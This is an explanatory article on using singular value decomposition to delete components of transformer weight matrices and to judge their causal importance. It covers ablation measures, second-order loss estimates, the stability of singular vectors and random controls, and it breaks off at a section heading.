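# Removing singular vectors from transformer weight matrices as a test of causal importance

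## Weight matrices, singular vectors and the idea of the test

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most of what it has learned is stored in its weight matrices, a few hundred large tables of numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any such matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one direction of the input and produces one direction of output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, delete some of these parts and measure how the behaviour changes. The deletion takes a few lines of code, but interpreting the result is harder because it depends on what the matrix does in the network, which measure the researcher picks and what "causal" means.

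### The transformer block

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This running vector, one per token position, is the residual stream. A stack of blocks works on it in turn. Each block holds an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to the vector rather than replacing it:

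x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding the product back. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last block, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Real models also rescale the vector before each layer, which most simplified accounts leave out.

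Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each with four matrices. The query matrix W_Q acts on the vector at the current position, and the key matrix W_K acts on the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. A softmax over the dot products of the results gives each position a weight. The value matrix W_V extracts content from each position, the head takes the weighted average of this content, and the output matrix W_O maps the average back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that W_Q and W_K always act together, as do W_V and W_O, so one can study the products W_QᵀW_K (which positions the head attends to) and W_O W_V (what it moves) instead of the four separate matrices. This choice affects which singular vectors one can remove, because the singular vectors of a product generally differ from those of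 its factors.

The MLP treats each position separately. In the older design an up projection maps the vector into a wider space, a nonlinear function acts on every entry there, and a down projection maps the result back. Many current models use a gated version, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give in a form equivalent to

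MLP(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ).

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Each block has seven kinds of matrix. Two of them, W_O and W_down, add their output directly to the residual stream, so deleting a part of either removes one fixed direction from that output. Deleting a part of W_Q, W_K, W_gate or W_up has a less direct effect, because their output goes through a softmax or a gate before it affects the stream.

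### Reading, scaling, writing

The decomposition of a matrix W is

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

The vᵢ are vectors of length one in the input space, all at right angles to each other, and the uᵢ are the same in the output space. The singular values σᵢ are numbers that are never negative, and by convention they run from largest to smallest. Applied to an input x, the sum becomes

Wx = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ.

In each term, or singular component, the dot product vᵢ · x measures how far the input lies along vᵢ, the read direction. Multiplying this number by the singular value σᵢ gives the length of a step along uᵢ, the write direction. Only the dot product depends on the input, since σᵢ is fixed by the weights.

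A small case can be worked by hand. Take the matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (−1, −3). The product WᵀW has rows (10, 6) and (6, 10). Its eigenvectors, the directions that it merely stretches, are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with stretching factors 16 and 4. The singular values of W are the square roots of these factors, 4 and 2, and the two eigenvectors, scaled to length one, are the read directions. To get the write directions, apply W to each: it sends (1, 1) to (4, −4) and (1, −1) to (2, 2), so u₁ points along (1, −1) and u₂ along (1, 1). Multiplied out, the two components are

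σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, with rows (2, 2) and (−2, −2),

σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ, with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1),

and they add up to W. Now feed in x = (1, 0). The top component contributes (2, −2), the bottom one (1, 1), and the total is (3, −1), as it should be. Feed in x = (1, −1) instead and the top component contributes nothing at all, in spite of its larger singular value, because this input has no part along (1, 1). The whole output, (2, 2), comes from the bottom component.

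The test uses singular vectors rather than the coordinates in which the computer stores the vectors because those coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation would change what the individual coordinates mean, but the singular values would stay the same and the singular vectors would rotate with everything else.

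Everything above treats x as a column and computes Wx, so the right singular vectors v read and the left ones u write. Many papers instead treat x as a row and compute xW, which swaps the roles. In *Beyond Components* (2025), a study of attention heads, the left vectors meet the input and the right ones go on to the unembedding. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) uses both layouts, with the matrix on the left for queries, keys and values and on the right for the attention output. The terms "read direction" and "write direction" avoid this ambiguity.

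### Removal, truncation and the Eckart–Young theorem

Removing a component means setting its singular value to zero and rebuilding the matrix, which is the same as subtracting σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from W. The edit applies to every input and every token position. Truncation to rank r keeps the r components with the largest singular values and removes the rest. Components with large singular values form the top of the spectrum, and those with small ones form the bottom. Sharma and colleagues call the bottom components "higher-order", a term newcomers may easily take to mean the top ones.

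Truncation is popular because of a 1936 theorem by Carl Eckart and Gale Young. The truncated matrix W_r is at least as close to W as any other matrix of rank at most r, in both the spectral and Frobenius norms. The spectral norm of the error W − W_r is the greatest length it can give to an input of length one, and equals σᵣ₊₁. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W − W_r, and equals √(σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …), where the sum runs to the last singular value.

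The theorem guarantees the smallest error in the matrix, but not the smallest change in the model's behaviour. One reason is that Eckart and Young's norms weight all input directions equally, while a trained network may use some far more than others. In the small example, the best rank-one approximation of W keeps the component with singular value 4 and drops the one with singular value 2. If the network only ever sent inputs along (1, −1) through this matrix, that approximation would output zero, while the worse one that keeps only the bottom component would reproduce the output exactly. Another reason is that the rest of the model may amplify a small change in the stream or be unaffected by a large one. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about large quantities inside a network in general, noting that size does not establish causal necessity because a later layer may cancel what an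 earlier one wrote.

Engineers were truncating matrices long before interpretability researchers took an interest. A square matrix of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, but at rank 512 its two sets of singular vectors need only about 4.2 million. Sharma and colleagues review this work on compression, which found that a model can behave much the same after its matrices are greatly reduced, though performance eventually declines as more components are removed. Earlier methods usually removed the same number of components from every matrix. Engineers remove components to make models smaller, and they don't need to know what those components did as long as the model still performs well on benchmarks.

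The idea that single components might have a meaning entered language model research largely through a 2022 proposal by Beren Millidge and Sid Black. They decomposed the MLP matrices and the W_O W_V products of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, passed the singular vectors through the unembedding and listed the tokens with the highest scores. Many lists had a clear theme, such as fire or politics, while random matrices gave no such lists. The top component often gave a list of frequent tokens instead. Millidge and Black also deleted a few components to see how this affected the related words.

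That last step was needed because a readable list does not show that the model uses the direction. Latent semantic analysis, a retrieval technique from the 1980s, finds readable themes by applying SVD to a table of word counts per document, with no network involved.

### Measuring the change

An effect size is the value of some measure after the removal minus its value before. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. When Sharma and colleagues truncated a single MLP input matrix in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, perplexity on its training data rose from 4.8 to 5.0, an increase of about 0.04 in loss, but accuracy on a set of factual questions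 improved. Whether a removal counts as harmful or helpful can therefore depend on the measure.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the edited model with the original one and leaves the true next token out of it:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln ( P(t) / Q(t) ),

summed over all tokens t, with P the original probabilities and Q the new ones. Suppose the model gave three possible tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 after the removal. If the first token was the right one, the loss at this position has not moved. The KL divergence is 0.42. It registers any change, then, improvements included, and it cannot be negative, so it carries no information about the direction of the change.

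For questions with a definite answer, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it for activation patching, a related experiment, partly because it can reveal parts of the network that work against the right answer. The logit difference doesn't measure what happens to all the other tokens.

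### What "causal role" can mean

Interpretability papers use "causal importance" loosely, and sometimes in a deliberately narrow sense. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) follows earlier work in defining it as how ablatable a part of the model is (ablating a part means knocking it out), and adds that ablations are "not truly causal" because interactions within the model affect them. The phrase covers four different claims, which need different evidence.

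The weakest claim is that a component has an effect, meaning that the output changes when the component is removed. Removal tests this directly. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain what one can conclude from such an intervention, using refusal (a model's declining to answer a harmful request) as their example. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, one can conclude that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

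A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. Damage from removing a component shows necessity only relative to a particular behaviour, set of inputs and threshold for failure. A component can also contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with logic gates. If an output requires both A and B, removing either one breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, removing just one changes nothing, and an experimenter who removes parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A null result from a single removal is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing.

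A component is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour remains when the other components are disabled. Removing the component cannot test this, so the experimenter has to keep it and remove the others, or restore it in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda give the toy example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both are necessary. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's correct output is sufficient to produce "Prize", but restoring the head's output is not.

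The most ambitious claim is that a component carries specific content, such as the sex of the person in the sentence or the name of a landmark. Damage from removing the component is, by itself, weak evidence for this. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the activations behind "The Colosseum is in" hold many facts at once (the text is English, it states a location, the landmark is the Colosseum), and an ablation hurts performance if *any* of them was needed.

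Comparison with a random direction is not enough to support a claim about a direction's content. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option, and tested whether the models' later explanations drew on that cue. In the strongest case, a fitted direction recovered the cue very well (R² of 0.95) and had a clearly larger effect than a geometrically matched random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on the identity of the cue. A claim about content needs a control like this, which keeps everything about the procedure except the content.

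An intervention on the right variable can succeed and still mislead about how the unmodified model works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) constructs a case in which the signal comes from a coordinate disconnected from the computation, and the intervention takes effect through a normally dormant coordinate that the unmodified model doesn't use. Removing singular vectors is less prone to this problem than inserting new values, because it only takes away what the matrix was contributing. However, the altered residual stream may still be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

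### Two uses of the test

Researchers remove singular vectors for two purposes, and the results need to be interpreted differently. The first is to survey a matrix to find which of its components matter, either for language in general or for a particular task. The decomposition supplies the candidates. *Beyond Components* does this by training masks over the singular directions of attention heads to find the directions the model uses for a task. A matrix of width 1,000 has 1,000 candidates, and some will have large effects on a small set of prompts by chance, so researchers need to retest the selected components on other prompts.

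The other use starts from a direction found by other means, often by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. A good probe shows that the property is decodable, but, as Joshi and colleagues stress, the model may not use it. To test whether the direction works through a particular matrix, one can remove the components whose read or write directions align with it and check whether the behaviour suffers more than under a comparable removal elsewhere. The probe's direction seldom coincides with one singular vector. It usually overlaps slightly with many of them, so removing them all also removes much else.

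*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) also uses an SVD to choose a direction to delete, but it decomposes the probe's matrix rather than one of the transformer's weight matrices. It subtracts the direction of the top right singular vector from the model's hidden states and compares the damage with that from random directions. It passes the altered states only through the final output layer, without rerunning the transformer's own computations. The experiment therefore tests whether the model's last step depends on the direction, but it can't show which weight matrix produced that direction or which later ones would have used it.

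Null results also mean different things in the two uses. If a survey finds that removing a component has no effect, the result is about that component, though redundant parts may hide its importance. If removing a probe's direction from one matrix has no effect, the direction may still affect the output through another matrix, or the model may have a second representation of the property that the probe missed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists among the common assumptions of probing studies that an ablation removes the full content of the concept. This is a strong assumption when the ablation removes only one direction from one matrix.

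## What a removal changes, worked out in algebra

The singular value decomposition gives the size of the change to a weight matrix when a singular value is set to zero. The effect on the model also depends on which inputs reach the matrix and how sensitive the loss is to its output, and neither can be determined from that matrix's weights alone.

### From the singular value to the output

For an input x, removing component i changes the layer's output y = Wx by

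Δy = −σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ.

The mean square of this change over many inputs is

E‖Δy‖² = σᵢ² E[(vᵢ · x)²] = σᵢ² vᵢᵀ M vᵢ,

where M = E[xxᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. When several components go at once, their squares simply add, because the write directions are at right angles to each other. Any interaction between the removed components therefore arises further on in the network.

Inputs to real layers are typically larger in some directions than in others, so the singular value alone doesn't predict the size of the output change. It would if M were a multiple of the identity. Compression methods correct for this by "whitening". *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) estimates M from a calibration set (a sample of ordinary text), finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = M, and decomposes WS instead of W. The squared output error of a truncation then equals the sum of the squared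 singular values that it drops. But the components of WS differ from those of W, and their read directions are no longer at right angles once mapped back through S⁻¹.

### From the output to the loss

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the vector whose dot product with a small change in y gives the resulting change in loss. To first order, removing the component changes the loss by

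ΔL ≈ g · Δy = −σᵢ (vᵢ · x)(uᵢ · g).

The formula has three factors, and a ranking by the singular value uses only one of them. Take three components of one matrix, with typical magnitudes for the other two factors:

| Component | Singular value | Input along v | Gradient along u | Output change | First-order loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
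| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Compare A and B. A has ten times the singular value, B changes the output twice as much, and A changes the loss fifteen times as much. With C included, the order is A, C, B by singular value, C, B, A by output change and C, A, B by loss change, so no two rankings agree. (A loss change of 3 is far too large for a linear estimate to be accurate, but dividing every gradient by 100 would leave the rankings as they are.)

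The table lists magnitudes, while the actual products have signs. Averaged over a data set, the first-order change is

−σᵢ E[(vᵢ · x)(uᵢ · g)] = −σᵢ uᵢᵀ G vᵢ,

where G = E[gxᵀ] is the gradient of the average loss with respect to W. The number uᵢᵀGvᵢ is also the derivative of the loss with respect to the singular value. If it is positive, shrinking σᵢ should lower the loss. Abbasi and colleagues use these signs in their whitened coordinates: they choose components across the whole model so that predicted increases and decreases nearly cancel. *Compress to Impress* (2025) derives the same formula but treats large negative values as a reason to prune. If G is the gradient of the loss, the algebra points the other way, since a negative derivative means that shrinking the component raises the loss.

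### When the first-order term vanishes

Training drives the gradient of the average loss towards zero. At a minimum G = 0, so the first-order estimate is zero for every component, including those the model cannot do without. Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, therefore go to second order and treat each singular value as a parameter. Write Hᵢⱼ for the second derivative of the loss with respect to σᵢ and σⱼ. Removing one component costs about

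ΔL ≈ ½ σᵢ² Hᵢᵢ,

and removing two costs

ΔL ≈ ½ σᵢ² Hᵢᵢ + ½ σⱼ² Hⱼⱼ + σᵢσⱼ Hᵢⱼ.

If H were the identity matrix, removal would increase the loss by σᵢ²/2, and the ranking by singular value would be right. The argument for dropping the first-order term applies to the data on which the model converged. On two hundred prompts from a single task, the average gradient may not be near zero, so the first-order term, which can be positive or negative, can dominate.

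Second derivatives are expensive, so Safari and Hutter estimate H from first derivatives using the empirical Fisher information. In this estimate Hᵢᵢ is the average of (∂Lₙ/∂σᵢ)², where Lₙ is the loss on sample n. Substituting it gives

½ σᵢ² Hᵢᵢ ≈ ½ E[aₙ²], with aₙ = −σᵢ ∂Lₙ/∂σᵢ.

Here aₙ is the first-order estimate of how much removing the component changes the loss on sample n, so the second-order (Fisher) term is half the mean of aₙ². If aₙ is 0.2 on half the samples and −0.2 on the rest, the first-order average is zero but the Fisher term is 0.02.

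The estimate assumes, as *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) states in its proof, that the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) equals the Fisher information at the optimum of a likelihood-based loss. The empirical Fisher information also uses only the token that actually came next. Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complete-SVD* that it penalises changes only in that token's log-probability, which is one of the many directions in which the logits could move.

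Because of the cross term σᵢσⱼHᵢⱼ, the effect of removing two components together can differ from the sum of their single effects. Suppose σᵢ = σⱼ = 1 and Hᵢᵢ = Hⱼⱼ = 1. Removing either component alone raises the loss by 0.5. If Hᵢⱼ = 0.9, removing both raises it by 1.9, nearly twice the sum of the single effects. If Hᵢⱼ = −0.9, removing both raises it by only 0.1, because each removal largely offsets the other.

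Cross terms also let the remaining components compensate for a removed one. Safari and Hutter calculate the best adjustment of the remaining singular values, after which a single removal raises the loss by σᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ). In the example with Hᵢⱼ = 0.9, raising the remaining singular value from 1 to 1.9 reduces the increase from 0.5 to 0.095. Adding this adjustment to an existing whitened method lowered perplexity from 53.2 to 23.8 when 60 percent of the parameters were removed from Meta's OPT-6.7B. Also using the formula to choose which components to remove lowered it only to 23.4, though whitening had already improved the ranking. The unadjusted increase is the relevant one for a causal test, which measures what the component contributes to the model as it stands.

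For KL divergence, no assumption about convergence is necessary. The divergence is zero before the edit and can't be negative, so its first-order term vanishes on every input. To second order it equals half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, also gives an exact relation between the two measures:

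loss change = KL divergence + (p − e) · Δℓ.

The vector p holds the original probabilities, e has a 1 at the token that actually came next and 0 elsewhere, and Δℓ is the vector of logit changes. For example, a model might give three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a removal might change their logits by 0, 0.1 and −0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.002. If the second token came next, the loss falls by 0.068, because the signed term contributes −0.070 and the divergence contributes +0.002. The signed term averages to zero if the next token follows the model's predicted distribution, but on a single prompt it can easily be thirty times the size of the divergence.

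### Splitting the cost into an input side and an output side

Estimating H for every matrix takes many gradients. A common shortcut assumes that the input and the sensitivity to the output vary independently. The cost of a removal is then proportional to

σᵢ² × (vᵢᵀ M vᵢ) × (uᵢᵀ N uᵢ),

where M is the input matrix from above and N measures how strongly a change in each direction of y affects the final output. This is the Kronecker-factored approximation, or K-FAC. Kalle and colleagues build N from the derivatives of the logits, which makes the formula an estimate of the squared distance that the logits move. Other methods build it from the Fisher information.

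Including the output side reduced the loss from compression in a test by Kalle and colleagues. They compressed the layers of Llama 3-8B to 90 percent of their parameters, using text from WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles) for calibration. A method that weights only the input side raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 6.1 to 10.1, while a KL-divergence method that weights both sides raised it to 8.3. Their own method, which counts all logit changes equally, raised it to 8.7, but did better than the KL method on the Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 23.0 against 27.1. Even a well-founded ranking of components therefore depends on the output measure and on the text used to assess it.

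The independence assumption fails for specialised components. Suppose vᵢ · x is 10 on one input in a hundred and zero otherwise, and uᵢ · g is 1 on those same inputs and zero otherwise. The mean square of the product is 1, but the product of the separate mean squares is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, a hundred times too small. Interpretability researchers hope to find components that matter only in one rare context, and the shortcut would rank such components far down the list. *LSVD* (2026), which works in coordinates where ½σᵢ² is the predicted loss increase, also notes that the prediction can over- or underestimate the empirical-Fisher loss by different amounts in different layers and heads.

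### Zeroing and mean replacement

Write c = vᵢ · x for the input along the read direction, with mean m and standard deviation s over a large sample. Zeroing deletes σᵢcuᵢ. Mean replacement puts the average contribution σᵢmuᵢ in its place, so the change is only −σᵢ(c − m)uᵢ. The mean squares are

zeroing: σᵢ² (m² + s²)

mean replacement: σᵢ² s².

With m = 5 and s = 0.1, zeroing gives 25.01 σᵢ² and mean replacement gives 0.01 σᵢ². A constant vector makes up 99.96 percent of what zeroing removes. Removing this vector might make the model fail badly, because its later layers were trained with it present, even though the component's output hardly varies between inputs. If m = 0, zeroing and mean replacement are identical.

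The first-order loss change splits in the same way:

−σᵢ E[c (uᵢ · g)] = −σᵢ m E[uᵢ · g] − σᵢ Cov(c, uᵢ · g).

Mean replacement drops the first term on the right and keeps the covariance, which depends on how the component varies across inputs. It is equivalent to deleting the component and adding the fixed vector σᵢmuᵢ to the layer's bias. Xu states this equivalence explicitly for the unembedding and computes the mean from documents not used to measure the effect.

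The replacement can also come from another specific prompt. *Beyond Components* uses masks that blend each component's input on a normal prompt with its input on a corrupted one, a slightly changed version with a different correct answer. With the mask at zero, the change is −σᵢ vᵢ · (x − x′) uᵢ, where x′ is the input from the corrupted prompt. This keeps whatever the two prompts have in common. On a pronoun task, for instance, the component would lose what distinguishes a male name from a female one but keep what it carries about the rest of the sentence. The same component can therefore have a large effect under zeroing, a small one under mean replacement and an intermediate one here.

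### Removing a direction found by other means

Suppose a probe has produced a direction d of length one in the residual stream, and a researcher wants to know whether a certain matrix uses it. Suppose too that the read direction v₁ has cosine 0.6 with d. Then

d = 0.6 v₁ + 0.8 w,

where w has length one and is at right angles to v₁. Removing component 1 blocks the part along v₁, which is 0.6² = 36 percent of d's squared length. The other 64 percent still passes through the matrix.

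The share of d's effect that disappears may be much larger or smaller than the share of d along the removed direction, because the matrix amplifies the two parts of d differently. Suppose w is another read direction. If σ₁ = 10 and w's singular value is 1, the removal reduces the squared length of Wd from 36 + 0.64 to 0.64, a loss of 98 percent. If the singular values are swapped, the loss is under 1 percent.

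Removing v₁ also deletes the v₁ component of every other input direction. For example, the direction e = 0.8v₁ − 0.6w is at right angles to d and could stand for an unrelated property. It loses 64 percent of its squared length, more than d does, so if the behaviour then changes, the cause may be the loss to e rather than to d.

A cleaner edit for this purpose replaces W with W(I − ddᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. This blocks d at this matrix and leaves inputs orthogonal to d unchanged, but it removes a singular component only if d is a read direction. Both edits leave d in the residual stream, where other heads in the same layer and all later layers still receive it. To block those routes, the experimenter has to subtract (d · x)d from the stream itself, which tests whether the model uses d anywhere after that point.

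A feature may overlap imperfectly with a single singular vector even when the matrix was trained specifically to detect that feature. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) analyses a simplified attention head that has to respond to one pair of features, x₁ in one token and y₁ in the other. After training, the head's matrix has a single component, with singular vectors proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. Each Σ is the sum of the outer products of all the features in that kind of token. The singular vectors align with the features if both sums are multiples of the identity, which means the features are spread evenly over all directions. Otherwise the singular vectors tilt away from directions where the features are concentrated. If Σ_X is diagonal with entries 9 and 1 and x₁ points along (1, 1), the singular vector points along (1/9,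 1), and its cosine with x₁ is about 0.78.

### Near-equal singular values

If two singular values are equal, the matrix does not determine the two components. Their sum is

σ (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ),

and rotating the pair v₁, v₂ within its plane, together with u₁, u₂ by the same angle, gives exactly the same sum. Every rotation is a valid decomposition, and software returns one of them more or less by accident. Only the plane as a whole has a meaning.

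When singular values are nearly equal, the decomposition is unique, but a small change to the matrix can turn the singular vectors by a large angle. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013) illustrate this in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* with a diagonal matrix A whose entries are 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Its read directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a small matrix E, of spectral norm √2 ε, turns A into the matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). The singular values are still 1 + ε and 1 − ε, but the read directions have turned by 45 degrees, to (1, 1) and (1, −1). With ε = 0.001, the two matrices' outputs for the same input differ by at most about 0.14% of the input's length.

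However, removing only the top component would give very different estimates of how much it matters in A and A + E, even though the two models behave almost identically. For the input (1, 0), the top component of A produces the whole output, so removing it leaves zero. The top component of A + E produces only about half of the squared output, so removing it leaves the other half. Removing both components gives the same result in each model.

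Per-Åke Wedin proved the general bound in 1972, extending a theorem by Chandler Davis and William Kahan. In the form that O'Rourke and colleagues give for the top singular vector,

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂),

where θ is the angle by which the vector turns and ‖E‖ is the spectral norm of the perturbation. The singular values themselves are much steadier, since none of them can move by more than ‖E‖. For a vector in the middle of the spectrum, the relevant gap is the distance to its nearest neighbour on either side, as *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) sets out. A group of singular vectors can be stable even when its members aren't: for the space spanned by the top j, only the gap between σⱼ and σⱼ₊₁ counts. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives the corresponding bound for the read and write spaces together.

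How much this matters in practice depends on the matrix. The W_O W_V product of a GPT-2 head has at most 64 nonzero singular values, which decline roughly exponentially, so most are some distance from their neighbours. The remaining several hundred are zero, and their singular vectors are arbitrary, but removing them changes nothing. A full MLP matrix has more closely spaced singular values, with 4,096 between 0 and 40, or about 0.01 apart on average. The perturbation might come from rounding the weights to a lower-precision format or from a little more training. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies Wedin's theorem to the change in a weight matrix between successive training steps.

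Wedin's bound describes the worst case, though. O'Rourke and colleagues added random entries of ±1 to a 400 × 400 matrix of rank 2 with a gap of 8. The bound gave no useful limit there, but the sine of the angle between the original and perturbed singular vectors usually stayed below 0.2. Trained matrices don't generally have such low rank, so this result doesn't guarantee stability for them. A researcher can check stability directly by perturbing the weights slightly, recomputing the decomposition and repeating the removal. If the effect changes a lot, it makes more sense to treat all the singular vectors with similar singular values as one group.

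### The components depend on the chosen matrix

Several equally correct matrices can describe the same layer, and each has its own singular vectors. Most current models divide the residual vector by its overall size before each layer and multiply every coordinate by a learned weight. These weights form a diagonal matrix Γ, so the layer computes WΓz, where z is the rescaled vector. One can decompose W, or first "fold in" the weights and decompose WΓ. Let W again be the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (−1, −3), with singular values 4 and 2 and top read direction (1, 1). If the learned weights are 1 and 2, then WΓ has rows (3, 2) and (−1, −6). Its singular values are about 6.6 and 2.4, and its top read direction has turned by 26 degrees, to about (0.33, 0.94). The layer computes the same function either way, but removing the top component of WΓ is a different edit from removing the top component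 of W. The folded version is better for comparison with a probe's direction, because its read directions use the coordinates of the residual stream.

Centring the unembedding removes directions that cannot affect the prediction. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but an unembedding may have a large singular component that does little more than that. Suppose there are only two tokens, with unembedding rows (3, 1) and (3, −1). The top component, with singular value 4.2, adds equal amounts to both logits, so removing it has no effect on the prediction. The bottom component, with singular value 1.4, determines which token is more likely. Xu subtracts the average row from every row before decomposing the matrix, which reduces the useless component to zero. Some models subtract the mean of the residual vector's coordinates before the unembedding, and for these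 Xu also removes the corresponding input direction. In Pythia-1B, a small open model of width 2,048, this leaves 2,047 directions.

Biases require a similar choice. *Beyond Components* appends a constant 1 to the input and adds the bias to the matrix as an extra row, so that one decomposition covers both. A singular component may then include part of the bias, and zeroing the component removes that part along with the component's response to the input.

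In an attention head, one can decompose either the separate matrices or their products. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_V with AW_V and W_O with W_O A⁻¹ leaves the product W_O W_V, and hence the head's output, unchanged, but it can change the singular values and singular vectors of the factors. Decomposing W_V alone can therefore give different components for two heads that compute the same function. The product doesn't have this ambiguity, and both its read and write directions lie in the residual stream.

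W_QᵀW_K has the same advantage, but it has no write direction. For a current token r and an earlier token t, the attention score before scaling is

rᵀ W_QᵀW_K t = Σ σᵢ (uᵢ · r)(vᵢ · t),

so both singular vectors are read directions, one for each token. Removing component i subtracts σᵢ(uᵢ · r)(vᵢ · t) from the score. If vᵢ · t is the same for all the tokens under comparison, every score moves by the same amount and the softmax gives the same attention weights as before. Only differences between tokens along vᵢ count. Many current models complicate this further by rotating queries and keys according to their positions, which puts a different rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K for every distance between tokens. There is then no single product to decompose.

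Whitening and Fisher weighting also change the matrix being decomposed. The tenth component in a compression paper therefore usually differs from the tenth component of the raw weights, and a result about one doesn't apply to the other.

### Random controls in formulas

A removal always takes something away, so its effect needs a comparison. Let P be the projection onto the k directions under test, for example P = Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ over a band, and let μ be the mean input. Mean replacement changes the input by

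δ = −P(x − μ).

A rank-matched control draws a random subspace with the same number of directions and, with Q as its projection, applies

δ′ = −Q(x − μ).

Both formulas also hold for zeroing, with μ = 0. The comparison tests whether these k directions matter more than k arbitrary ones. In a space of n dimensions, Q captures on average k/n of the squared length of x − μ, while a band may capture much more or much less, so the two changes usually differ in size.

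A size-matched control corrects for this by rescaling the random change on every input:

δ″ = −λ Q(x − μ), with λ = ‖P(x − μ)‖ / ‖Q(x − μ)‖.

Suppose a band holds 5 percent of the directions but 20 percent of the squared length. A random subspace of the same rank captures about 5 percent of the squared length, so λ is about √(20/5) = 2. With λ = 2, the rescaled change reverses the sign of the random part instead of deleting it. Because λ varies from input to input, no fixed edit of the weights can reproduce this change. Xu draws eight random subspaces and uses size-matched changes to show that the unembedding's smallest singular directions affect the prediction more than expected from their length.

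Where one matches the size also matters. Changes of equal length at the input of W generally have different lengths at its output, because W amplifies some directions more than others. For a single weight component it is natural to match at the output, replacing the write direction with a random direction r of length one:

δy = −σᵢ (vᵢ · x) r.

This has the same length as the real change on every input, so any difference in effect comes from the direction. To first order, this means comparing (uᵢ · g)² with the average of (r · g)², which is ‖g‖²/n. If the output has 1,024 dimensions and the gradient has length 32, the gradient along a random direction has a typical size of 1. In the earlier table, component A has a gradient of 3 along its write direction, so removing it has three times the effect of a random change of the same length. Removing component B has a tenth of the effect of such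 a random change.

A rank-matched control is much easier for a top component to beat. Deleting a random input direction q changes the output by −(q · x)Wq, and for a square matrix, the mean square of ‖Wq‖ is the average squared singular value of W. The top component has the largest singular value. Unless the inputs are unusually small along v₁, removing that component will therefore produce a larger output change than the control, and probably a larger loss, even if its output is not particularly useful to the model.

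## Removing bands of the spectrum across a whole model

Deleting one component from one matrix usually changes a large model's behaviour too little to measure. Researchers therefore compare the top, middle and bottom of the spectrum by deleting whole bands, often the same band in every layer at once. Surprisingly, the smallest components can matter more than larger ones in these experiments.

### The bottom band of a fine-tuned BERT

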